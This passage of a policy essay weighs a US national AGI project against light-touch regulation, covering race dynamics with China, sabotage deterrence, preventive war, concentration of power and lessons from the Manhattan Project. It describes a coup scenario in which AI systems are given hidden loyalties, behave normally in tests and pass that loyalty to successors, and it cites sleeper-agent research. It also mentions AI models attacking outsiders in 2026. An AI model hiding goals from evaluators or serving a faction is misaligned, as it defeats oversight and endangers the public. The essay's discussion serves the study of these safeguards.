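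The catastrophic risks alone don't change the best reply, which is still to race. Holding back becomes clearly better only in the last row, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation could reduce many of the risks. The two sides disagree mostly about whether that increase is justified. A reader who thinks no agreement with China would last has no reason to accept the higher value.

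In other models too, rivals' responses depend on the risks of AI development. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two identical countries choosing between normal and accelerated development. Both tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. When the risks look larger, cooperation becomes more stable, but both may still accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) also finds that risks that build up for everyone could create conditions for cooperation.

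Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, also consider the size of the lead. In their model, a state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Two countries are most tempted to race when they are almost level, because cutting corners could decide who wins. A country far ahead is freer to pause, though the one behind may keep racing if it doesn't fear a catastrophe enough. By this reasoning, a project that lengthened the American lead to 8.7 months would make an American pause more likely, while one that left it at 3.7 months would make a pause less likely.

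In the model, a pause is also more attractive when the winner gains less at the loser's expense. A national project could therefore encourage a pause by promising China a share of the benefits, if it could make the promise credible. Under light-touch regulation, companies already share some of the benefits by publishing research and selling abroad.

### Is China already racing?

Aschenbrenner replies that the race will happen anyway. *Situational Awareness* predicts that the Chinese Communist Party will have launched a formidable AGI effort by about the time Washington starts a project. He also argues that a treaty wouldn't help, in a passage that *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes and disputes. In his view, governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lag of a few months might be permanent, so each would expect the other to break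 the agreement.

Evidence that China isn't racing now is not enough to refute the case for an American national project. If China would start racing once superintelligence looked close, a project that waited for proof would lose valuable time.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), the most recent attempt at such an estimate, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider three risks: that the United States loses the race, that the race starts a war, and that people lose control of AI. They point out that Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the US lead for safety work depends on three conditions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to persuade China to accept a safety regime, or impose one without unacceptable losses. The US government would also have to want such a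 regime, and they see little sign of this under President Trump.

They also doubt that China is trying to win a race to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than during the nuclear arms race, and agree with the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that people linked to the United States invented and spread almost all of the story that China is racing. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government fears falling behind.

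Chinese officials' statements and actions in 2025 mostly fit this view. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that the two countries could keep AI under control if they worked together. In July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August set targets for how widely people and businesses would use AI, and didn't announce a race to superintelligence. But a government racing in secret could have said the same things, and widespread AI use would also help China race later.

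Other evidence points towards competition. In 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, presented a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. That is a company's plan, but people in Washington treat similar plans by American companies as part of a race. Chinese developers have also reportedly copied American models, and Beijing is reportedly interested in limiting foreign access to Chinese ones. China is clearly competing in AI, but there is much less public evidence that its government is racing to superintelligence in particular.

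If that is right, Aschenbrenner's project could start the race it was supposed to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They don't say what the United States should do if China were certain to race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. Aschenbrenner might answer that a small chance of permanent Chinese dominance is reason enough to prepare, but preparation that Beijing can see may increase that chance.

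### Sabotage as a deterrent

China could also respond by slowing the project down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence without interfering. If the rival lost control of it, everyone would be in danger, and if the rival kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore disable the project before it finished, and each state would hold back because it expected its rivals to do this. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

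The attacks could escalate in steps. Spies would first learn what the project was doing. Insiders or hackers could then damage training data or make chips fail more often, and the engineers might take this for bad luck. If that didn't work, a state could openly attack the computers that run cooling and power, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also think defence is close to hopeless, because no one can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars.

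*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a "Manhattan Project" in the desert would be easy to see from space, easy to attack, and extremely escalatory. It also rejects a hands-off approach, but that approach has no export controls or required testing, so it is looser than the light-touch reference case. It proposes that governments deter each other's most dangerous projects, keep AI chips and model weights away from terrorists, and otherwise compete.

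If rival states would sabotage a project close to building superintelligence, a national project faces a danger that Aschenbrenner's plan hardly addresses. Saboteurs would have to disable only one project, rather than each of five companies. But private ownership wouldn't protect a company about to build superintelligence, since rivals would fear the result whoever owned it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that sabotage stops large data centres but not better algorithms or chips, so a developer could eventually reach the same capability with less equipment in places that are harder to find. Deterrence also works only if every government believes the threat and knows where the others draw the line. A leader who wrongly believed that a rival was training a forbidden model might order an attack on a harmless data centre.

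Better security could make things worse, because if a project stopped every hacker and spy, rivals would have only missiles left. It is hard to say how close the world is to that point. States have caused surprisingly little severe damage with cyberattacks, even during wars. But the British test of OpenAI's newest models suggests that covert attacks will get cheaper, though defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first.

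*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects great powers threatening to attack each other to enforce limits on AI, and instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND also recommend resilience. They think the United States should care more about avoiding a strategic disaster than about winning, and should prepare for whatever course AI development takes. A country could do this under either option, although a government that had committed everything to one project might find it harder to accept second place.

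### Preventive war and war games

A preventive war is one a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines which conditions would push states towards such a war over AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines the same question. The newsletter Import AI summed up the conclusion as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Leaders who expect only a modest economic boost from AI have little reason to risk a war over it.

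To get money from Congress, supporters of a national AI project would have to persuade politicians that superintelligence is near and will determine who rules the world. Chinese officials would hear the same speeches, so a public campaign for the project could raise the risk of a preventive attack even before the project had trained a model.

Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to think an attack unlikely. They expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they add that leaders have taken such risks before, as in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. An AI race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, where a war could start for other reasons.

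In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between states more stable. One reason to think so is that countries misjudge each other most easily while nobody knows what AI can do, so it might be better to shorten that period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition invites disaster. Kreps's argument is stronger for the risk of war than for the risk of losing control of AI, because going faster leaves less time to learn how to control it.

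People have simulated rival states' responses in a game, since they can't run the experiment for real. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies and decide on research and policy, and facilitators tell them what happens next. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) described what the facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. According to Katzke and Futerman, countries that were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Without an earlier treaty on how the winner would treat them, they saw the winner's AI as a threat to their existence. International agreements also came up repeatedly, though they didn't always hold.

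The games can help planners find moves they might overlook, but they provide little evidence of how likely those moves are. Players know the exercise is about transformative AI, and believing that AI will be transformative makes an attack more attractive. They face no real consequences if they miscalculate. The designers and facilitators decide what technology is possible and whether a risky action succeeds, and the findings rest on the facilitators' experience. The games also didn't compare a national project with light-touch regulation while holding everything else equal. They support the claim that losing a race can make people aggressive, but they can't show how much more aggressive a national project would make Beijing.

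### Whether light-touch regulation provokes China less

Barnett and Scher rated light-touch regulation better on war risk partly because they expect it to provoke other countries less. This assumes that Beijing distinguishes American companies from the American state, but Beijing has good reasons not to make that distinction.

The US government restricts which chips China may buy, and would do so in both reference cases. In 2025 it published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title, and in September 2026 Trump said that whoever wins AI wins. The Pentagon buys models from the same companies that sell them to the public, and it punished Anthropic for refusing its terms. Chinese law requires China's companies to help its intelligence services, so Chinese officials may assume that American companies help US intelligence.

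China has already reacted strongly to measures that Washington took without a national project. In October 2025, after the United States widened its export restrictions, Beijing announced new controls on rare earths, metals needed for chips and many weapons. It suspended them in November after Trump met President Xi Jinping. This suggests that China responds to what the US government does to it, whoever owns the laboratories, and that the response can be temporary if the two governments make a deal. The United States has since allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing either.

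Even so, a project would look different to the Chinese government. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three reasons for thinking that no race to AGI was under way in 2025: governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and leading laboratories, and many of the best models were open-weight. The reference project would change all three on the American side by bringing in public money, vetting its staff and keeping its weights secret. It would also stop selling its best models, which would give Chinese developers more reason to steal them. So light-touch regulation probably provokes China less, but mainly because China can see and use much of what the companies make.

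A national project might make an agreement with China easier to reach, but only if the government wants an agreement more than it wants to win. The project's director could promise that all five companies will stop and let inspectors check, whereas no one can make that promise under light-touch regulation. Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easier to tell apart from ordinary AI than most military uses are, which makes an agreement easier to verify. The companies' largest data centres train commercial products and might train superintelligence too, so inspectors could find a separate government site easier to judge.

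The earlier illustration shows how much a difference in provocation would matter. Suppose China either speeds up by 20% at once or doesn't react, and the chance of a speed-up is 60% under a project and 30% under light-touch regulation. The average American lead is 5.7 months with a project that works at full strength immediately, and 4.5 months under light-touch regulation. If the merger takes a year, as described above, the project's average lead is only 3.3 months. An immediate project keeps its advantage unless it raises the chance of a Chinese speed-up by more than 53 percentage points. With a year-long merger, an increase of five points is enough to cancel the advantage.

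The project looks less favourable when judged by the date China reaches AGI. On average, China gets there in month 27 with the project and in month 28.5 without it, however well the merger goes. The lead matters more if safety researchers mainly need access to nearly finished systems, while China's arrival date matters more if they need more time overall or if governments need time to negotiate.

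## Weighing the concentration of power

The director of the reference project has the authority to stop every large training run, but that same authority is easy to abuse. The director could reserve the best model for the president's staff, tell it to break into a political opponent's computers, or have engineers train it to obey one person. Few people outside the project would know, and none could refuse the order.

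Leaders who wanted to misuse an army or a ministry have always needed many people to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI would remove this need by letting a leader replace soldiers and officials with systems that never refuse. It also warns that developers could give AI systems hidden loyalties, and that a few people could keep AI with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking for themselves. The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in these fields. The risk from loyal systems also depends on armies and governments using them.

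### How a single project concentrates power

In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe several ways merging the developers would concentrate power. The most obvious is that no competitor would be left to expose misconduct. Suppose a company trained its model to give slightly misleading answers about a tax bill. Engineers at the other four companies could put the same questions to their own models, notice the pattern and gain customers by publishing it. In a national project, almost everyone able to recognise the problem would work for the director. However, the events of 2026 give this argument only limited support, because a victim and employees, not competitors, exposed OpenAI's failures.

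A national project would also give the public less access to strong models. Competing companies have to sell good products quickly and cheaply, while a project without rivals can keep its best work to itself. A newspaper investigating the government might have to use a model two years older than the one helping officials answer its questions. Companies hold models back too. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that a handful of them are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. According to UMass Amherst's *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument for AI sovereignty*, the limited release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 is one reason some countries are considering Chinese open-source code. But a company that holds a model back for long loses sales to its rivals, so its delays are likely to be shorter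 than a national project's.

Hadshar and Davidson also expect a single project to work more closely with the White House. A president can supervise one project more closely than five companies. In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and said it would fight the resulting punishment in court, but a project director who refused the president would probably lose the job. The project would also gain resources that no company has, such as secret intelligence, and the government would lose a source of independent advice.

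Finally, a single project would make it easier to hide systems that are loyal to a few people. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how this could happen:

1. The head of an AI project replaces most of the staff with obedient AI systems.
2. The head orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor, while behaving normally in tests.
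4. The armed forces buy the resulting systems, which later carry out a coup.

Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, so the third step has some basis in experiment. But nobody has shown that a hidden loyalty can survive several generations of models and military testing. A single project would leave fewer independent experts to look for hidden loyalties. Strict security would make this worse, because the rules that keep spies away from the weights and training data also keep out people who might notice tampering. Forethought therefore recommends security that also restrains senior executives.

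A project could have internal checks on its power. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that it let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, that it publish its risk analyses, and that it be forbidden to lobby politicians or invest in the media. They consider these checks weaker than competition from rival projects because the checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that stopped licensing good models would lose its customers, but the project's director could do so and lose nothing.

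The contrast is less sharp if one company pulls far ahead, for example by automating its own research. It could then ignore its competitors almost as safely as a government monopoly could. Forethought suggests the law could require such a leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

### Why good intentions are not enough

A single winner would be a problem even if its leaders were kind, because everyone else would depend on their continued goodwill, as a slave does on a gentle master's. They would lack what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in your life at will, whether or not they use it. On this view, even a benevolent project would take away people's freedom by making itself unstoppable.

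The leaders of a national project might not stay kind. People behave well partly because others can reward or punish them, and someone with enough power no longer has to care about that. Subordinates stop bringing them bad news, and ambitious people compete to take over. With several developers of similar strength, the others could punish one that behaved badly, although they could also collude.

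These are reasons to avoid creating a single winner, but they don't show that every alternative is better. Someone who thinks competing companies would probably lose control of AI could accept some domination for the sake of survival.

### Why several companies may not be enough

Barnett and Scher argue that having several developers doesn't rule out a seizure of power or extreme inequality. They accept that it may make a seizure less likely, but point out that someone could still seize power through methods such as extortion, which don't require a monopoly.

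80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* explains how inequality could turn into political control. Governments now have a practical reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, because workers pay taxes. If AI did most of the work and a few companies paid most of the tax, officials would depend on those companies instead. People could still vote, but AI might change the economy faster than voters could respond through elections. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) also lists massive wealth inequality among the ways a few people could gain control of a democracy. No company earns 1% of the world's income today, so income would have to become much more concentrated for this to happen.

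The strongest argument for a project on these grounds is that companies with superhuman AI could become more powerful than the state. Barnett and Scher say that centralisation may be crucial for the government to keep control of society and its monopoly on force. But a project doesn't guarantee that control. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government merges all AI development under a nine-member council, and the leading company gets three seats. The company also supplies the council's AI advisers, which subtly favour it until its executives effectively run the project.

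Another problem with having several developers is that more people are in a position to try to seize power. Suppose, for illustration, that each such person has a 2% chance of trying. A national project has two such people, the director and the president, while light-touch regulation has six, the president and five chief executives. The chance that at least one of them tries is about 4% with the project and 11% with light-touch regulation. Light-touch regulation is then safer only if each attempt is less than about a third as likely to succeed as an attempt under the project.

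That seems plausible for a chief executive whose rivals have equally good models and whose government has an army. It is less clear for a president, who commands the army under both options and could pressure the companies one at a time. So light-touch regulation deserves its better grade for lock-in only if the companies stay close in capability and the president can't get all of them to cooperate.

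### Who could remove the people in charge

It is more useful to ask who could dismiss the people running AI development if they abused their position than to ask whether governments or billionaires are more dangerous. The political debate over ownership is mostly about the second question.

Writing for the R Street Institute in June 2026, Thierer rejects both outright government ownership and "soft" nationalisation, his term for public stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that competition is how people discover which ideas work, and that officials who part-own AI systems would end up choosing which companies and technical solutions to support. He also thinks the history of government control over communications shows a danger to free speech. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

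Under Thierer's arrangement, a company's board can dismiss its chief executive, but this power can be weak in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. At Meta, the other shareholders can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg because he controls a majority of the votes. Customers can't remove anyone, but they can switch to a competitor, so Thierer's case holds as long as there are competitors. The arrangement does little for people who are harmed by a company but aren't its customers.

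Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls control of AI a "sovereignty question" that the people must win. He complains that the public can't see inside the AI companies and that their owners answer to nobody, and he wants the government to take the companies without paying. His earlier version of the argument, Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, proposes using the Defense Production Act, though he admits that the Act may not allow full nationalisation. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills. Ackerman hopes that judges will abandon that precedent, if necessary after politicians have added justices to the Court.

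Ackerman's objection to private owners is stronger than his remedy. Voters could remove a president who controlled the companies, whereas they cannot remove Altman. But Ackerman's plan would expand presidential power and weaken the court that limits it, and he expects the armed forces to take operational control of the data centres. The next president would inherit all of this, even if Ackerman would never have trusted that person with it.

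Other supporters of public ownership would spread control more widely. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under congressional oversight if they fail financially. Local or regional utilities would own the data centres, so a president who took control of the laboratories would still need computing power from bodies that answer to other voters. But Schneier and Sanders don't want the laboratories to pursue AGI, so their plan is an alternative to the reference project rather than a safer version of it.

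Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* shares his worry about a handful of billionaires but rejects his solution. A half stake would carry enough votes to block a new board, unlike the small stake that OpenAI has discussed with the government. Whether this protected the public would depend on who cast those votes. If the president cast them, one person would have great influence over all of these companies at once.

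### Protections and how to test them

A protection does little good if the person it restrains can disable it. For each of five common proposals, the table shows who could disable it and what evidence would suggest that it works.

| Protection | Who could switch it off | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Board with statutory authority | The president, by dismissing its members | It refuses a step that the president wants, the work stops, and the members keep their seats |
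| Outside audit | The director or company managers, by restricting access | Auditors find hidden loyalties that another team has planted |
| Congressional oversight | A majority in Congress that doesn't want to look | Congress obtains records against the project's wishes and then changes its budget or rules |
| Competing sellers of access | Whoever grants the licences | The government's critics can buy models only a few months behind the best |
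| Whistleblower channels | Managers, by punishing staff or replacing them with AI | Reports reach the board, practices change, and the people who reported keep their jobs |

The board's members have become much harder to protect from dismissal since *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommended such a board in 2025. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling overturned a precedent from 1935 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, Congress can no longer bar the at-will dismissal of members of multi-member agencies that exercise executive power. A board that can forbid a government training run almost certainly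 exercises executive power.

The ruling leaves a little room for independent boards. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts said not all offices carry executive power. This might protect a board that only gives advice, but such a board couldn't stop anything. On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office while her case continued. Roberts cited the wording of the law and the country's tradition of shielding central banking from politics, but a new AI board would have no such tradition.

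Congress could still discourage a president from dismissing the board. If the law required the board's approval for every major step and allowed no temporary members, a president who dismissed the whole board would have nobody to approve the next step until the Senate confirmed replacements. This would delay a determined president and force at least some senators to take a public position. It would work less well if the president's party had a loyal majority in the Senate.

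Outside audits are easier to test. One team could secretly train loyalties into some copies of a model and leave others clean, then ask auditors to identify the disloyal ones. Without the clean copies, an auditor could get a perfect score by calling every model disloyal. The test also needs many disloyal copies. Auditors who found all of 10 planted loyalties could still be missing about a quarter of such cases, at the 95% confidence level. If they found all of 30, the figure would be about 10%. Even then, a director with better AI than the testing team might hide a loyalty more skilfully.

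Congress has the advantage that the president can't dismiss its members, and it can refuse to fund the project. The threat of losing funding would be much weaker if the project could support itself with licence income, which is a good reason to limit its right to make money. Members also need their own technical staff, or they will have to rely on the project's account of what it is doing. Hearings alone would be poor evidence that oversight works, since Congress can hold many of them without learning anything the director wants to hide.

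Competing sellers of access would give newspapers, courts and opposition parties better tools, but the project would still decide who gets a licence and for which models. A seller losing its licence after serving the government's critics would be a bad sign. So would a long gap between the project's best model and the best one on sale, whatever the official reason. Private companies can usefully be judged by the same signs, since they also choose who may use their strongest models.

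Whistleblowers can succeed even when official checks fail, but they need protection from dismissal. The legal scholar Gillian Metzger, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), considers the *Slaughter* ruling broad enough to cover virtually all federal employees. The Supreme Court had already let Trump dismiss members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who say they were punished for reporting wrongdoing. A national project's staff would therefore have reason to doubt that anyone independent would hear their case. Barnett and Scher suggest running drills with simulated whistleblower reports to test whether the channels work, though these can't show whether a frightened employee would use them. Automation weakens whistleblowing as a safeguard under either option, because a laboratory with few human employees has few potential witnesses.

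Another protection, buying military AI from several independent suppliers, is hard to combine with a single project. Forethought advises governments to do this so that one hidden loyalty can't spread through all the armed forces, and to make sure that nobody directs enough of these systems to stage a coup. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* also recommends several suppliers. Five frontier companies could be those suppliers, but the reference project would be the only source of the most advanced systems, so the armed forces would have to accept a single supplier or use weaker models for some of their work.

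Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many protections on the way to seizing power. It still expects the protections to reduce the risk substantially, because removing some of them requires more than one person's consent, and because a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try. The protections would be easiest to establish before a project had superhuman systems, while its director still depended on Congress for money and on human engineers for the work.

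## Testing the comparison with the Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner and the USCC both modelled their proposals for a national AI project on the Manhattan Project, and officials have adopted the comparison. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But people draw different lessons from the original. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* credits the Army with building and guarding the sites where the scientists could succeed. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons were about talent and steady research funding, and that China is the country applying them. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* treats the project as a warning against secrecy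 and national rivalry.

### How to use a precedent

All of these lessons have some basis in real events, so a general appeal to the Manhattan Project settles very little. A more careful comparison has four steps:

1. **State the claim that the precedent should support.** "We need a Manhattan Project" is too vague to test, while "secrecy kept the bomb from spreading" could turn out to be false.
2. **Check the facts, including the dates.** People tend to remember how the story ended and forget what its participants knew at the time.
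3. **List the differences that matter to that claim.** Software is easier to copy than a bomb. This matters a great deal for theft and hardly at all for whether leaders overestimate a rival.
4. **Look for a case that points the other way.** If a similar programme had a different result, something other than the shared features must explain it.

Critics often get the third step wrong by rejecting the comparison over any difference. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and found that many of their uses of the analogy don't need a close match. A historian can use the bomb to show how a government misjudged its rival, even if AI works nothing like uranium. The comparison is also useful when it shows that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. A close match matters most to people who want to copy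 an institution, as supporters of a national project do.

The Manhattan Project is also only one case. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that a single large shock could have changed how the early nuclear years ended. They therefore recommend learning more from how people formed beliefs and made decisions than from the outcome.

### The project and its German rival

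In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt approved a serious American effort in October 1941, and General Leslie Groves took charge of it in September 1942. The project cost $1.889 billion at the time, or around $30 billion today, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025). At its height it employed about 130,000 people, most of whom built or ran factories without knowing what the factories were for. Harry Truman learned the details only after Roosevelt's death made him president in April 1945.

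Most of the scientists who pushed for the Manhattan Project feared a German monopoly on the bomb. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a 2022 article by Haydn Belfield and a co-author in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, explains that they were wrong about the danger. Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, so the United States spent most of the project racing a country that had already dropped out. Hitler's armaments minister and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

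Belfield still thinks the scientists were right to start in 1942, given how little they knew. Their decision to continue once they learned more is harder to defend. In late 1944, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, heard that the Germans had abandoned their bomb program. He resigned, and security officials pressed him not to tell his colleagues why. He was the only scientist to leave for this reason. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. It tested a bomb in July, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

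After Germany's defeat, the bomb still had a military use because Japan was still fighting, but that wasn't why many of the scientists had agreed to build it. The episode suggests that good news about a rival may not stop a project once thousands of people have committed to it. An American AI project would still have a budget, a staff and a deadline if its director learned that China wasn't racing to superintelligence.

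The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. Experts believed the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in intercontinental missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four and the Americans about 40. Belfield argues that the rush hastened the arrival of a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

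These two cases show that a mistaken race is possible, but not how common such mistakes are. American officials also made the opposite error when they greatly underestimated the Soviet bomb programme after 1945. The history supports spending heavily on intelligence about China before and during any national project, rather than assuming that a feared rival will turn out to be harmless.

### Whether central control secured safety

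Supporters of a national project could cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a government can take a catastrophic risk seriously. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread and burn the whole atmosphere. According to Common Dreams, Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, later recalled thinking that if the danger was real, nobody should ever build the bomb, even if that meant living under the Nazis.

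Hans Bethe, another physicist, soon found reasons to think it couldn't happen. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a report of August 1946, by which time the United States had exploded five atomic bombs. They calculated that at every temperature the hot gas would radiate away more energy than fusing nitrogen would add, so the fire would go out. They admitted that their argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support, and recommended further work.

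This shows that scientists in a secret wartime project could raise an alarming question and get an answer. The answer was reassuring, so it doesn't show that their leaders would have stopped if it hadn't been. The physicists also had equations that let them rule out the danger on paper, whereas nobody can yet write a full safety case for AI far more advanced than today's.

Even with good equations, nuclear weapon designers could be badly wrong. In March 1954, the US government tested a hydrogen bomb that its designers expected to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb was inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

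The project had less success with ordinary laboratory safety. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium at Los Alamos when he dropped one onto it. The brick reflected enough neutrons back into the plutonium to start a brief chain reaction, and Daghlian died of radiation poisoning 25 days later. Nine months after Daghlian's accident, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold two half-shells apart around the same ball. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory then stopped doing such experiments by hand and ran them by remote control instead.

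Wartime pressure can't fully explain these deaths, because Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident. A central authority could have changed the procedure at any time, but did so only after a second death. OpenAI likewise slowed down in 2026 only after its models had attacked outsiders. A national project might be no better at acting on early warnings, though it could impose a new rule on every American laboratory at once.

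The government also overruled its experts on a much larger question, whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, a committee of scientific advisers under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war, recommended against it. Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later. The committee could only advise him, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants to avoid that weakness by giving an AI board the power to refuse.

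The US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, by contrast, suggests that central control can go with excellent safety when the person in charge insists on it. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme for more than 30 years, with great personal authority over designs, training and staff. The Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident since its first nuclear submarine put to sea in 1955. But the Navy runs similar reactors for decades and can learn from small failures, while a project racing to build AGI would keep working with systems that nobody had run before.

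### Whether secrecy prevented spread

The wartime project guarded its towns, censored letters and let people know only what their work required, but Soviet spies still got in. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, who had joined Los Alamos at 18, passed on information about the same design. Neither knew about the other's spying, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. Britain arrested Fuchs in 1950, and the United States never charged Hall.

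The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb on 29 August 1949. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved it one or two years. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) uses this record to argue against leaving most AI safety work until just before the decisive breakthrough. In Hatz's summary of the argument, rivals would stay close behind even if AI laboratories were as secure as Los Alamos, so the winner would have very little time for safety research. This challenges Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a lead on safety.

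The Soviet atomic test surprised Washington more because American officials had underestimated Soviet capabilities than because of spying. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, one American war plan assumed that the US nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956. Without the spies, the Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still at least five years earlier than that. Groves wrongly thought that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to process it, and even perfect security at Los Alamos would not have corrected those mistakes.

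Secrecy made this mistake harder to correct. In September 1944, two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. That was close to what happened, but Groves controlled most of the information and used the secrecy rules to prevent a proper debate. Secrecy also harmed military planning. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. An AI project that divided its staff into compartments could mislead its own government in the same way.

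Groves was also inconsistent about what he kept secret. Days after Hiroshima, he supported publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had made the bomb. He wanted to justify the expense and mark clearly what people could discuss. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem with the reactors at Hanford, and Groves removed the passage from the second. Soviet officials compared the two editions and noticed what was missing.

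The United States kept secrets from its allies too. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to work together on the bomb, and British scientists had helped build it. But the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, prohibited sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain. It also gave a civilian commission a monopoly over atomic research (Berger, 2026, *Who should hold the keys?*). Most members of Congress didn't know about the wartime agreements. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952. It had already restarted its research and might have built one anyway, but the law gave it another reason. An AI project that excluded allies could similarly push them to train their own frontier models or adopt Chinese ones.

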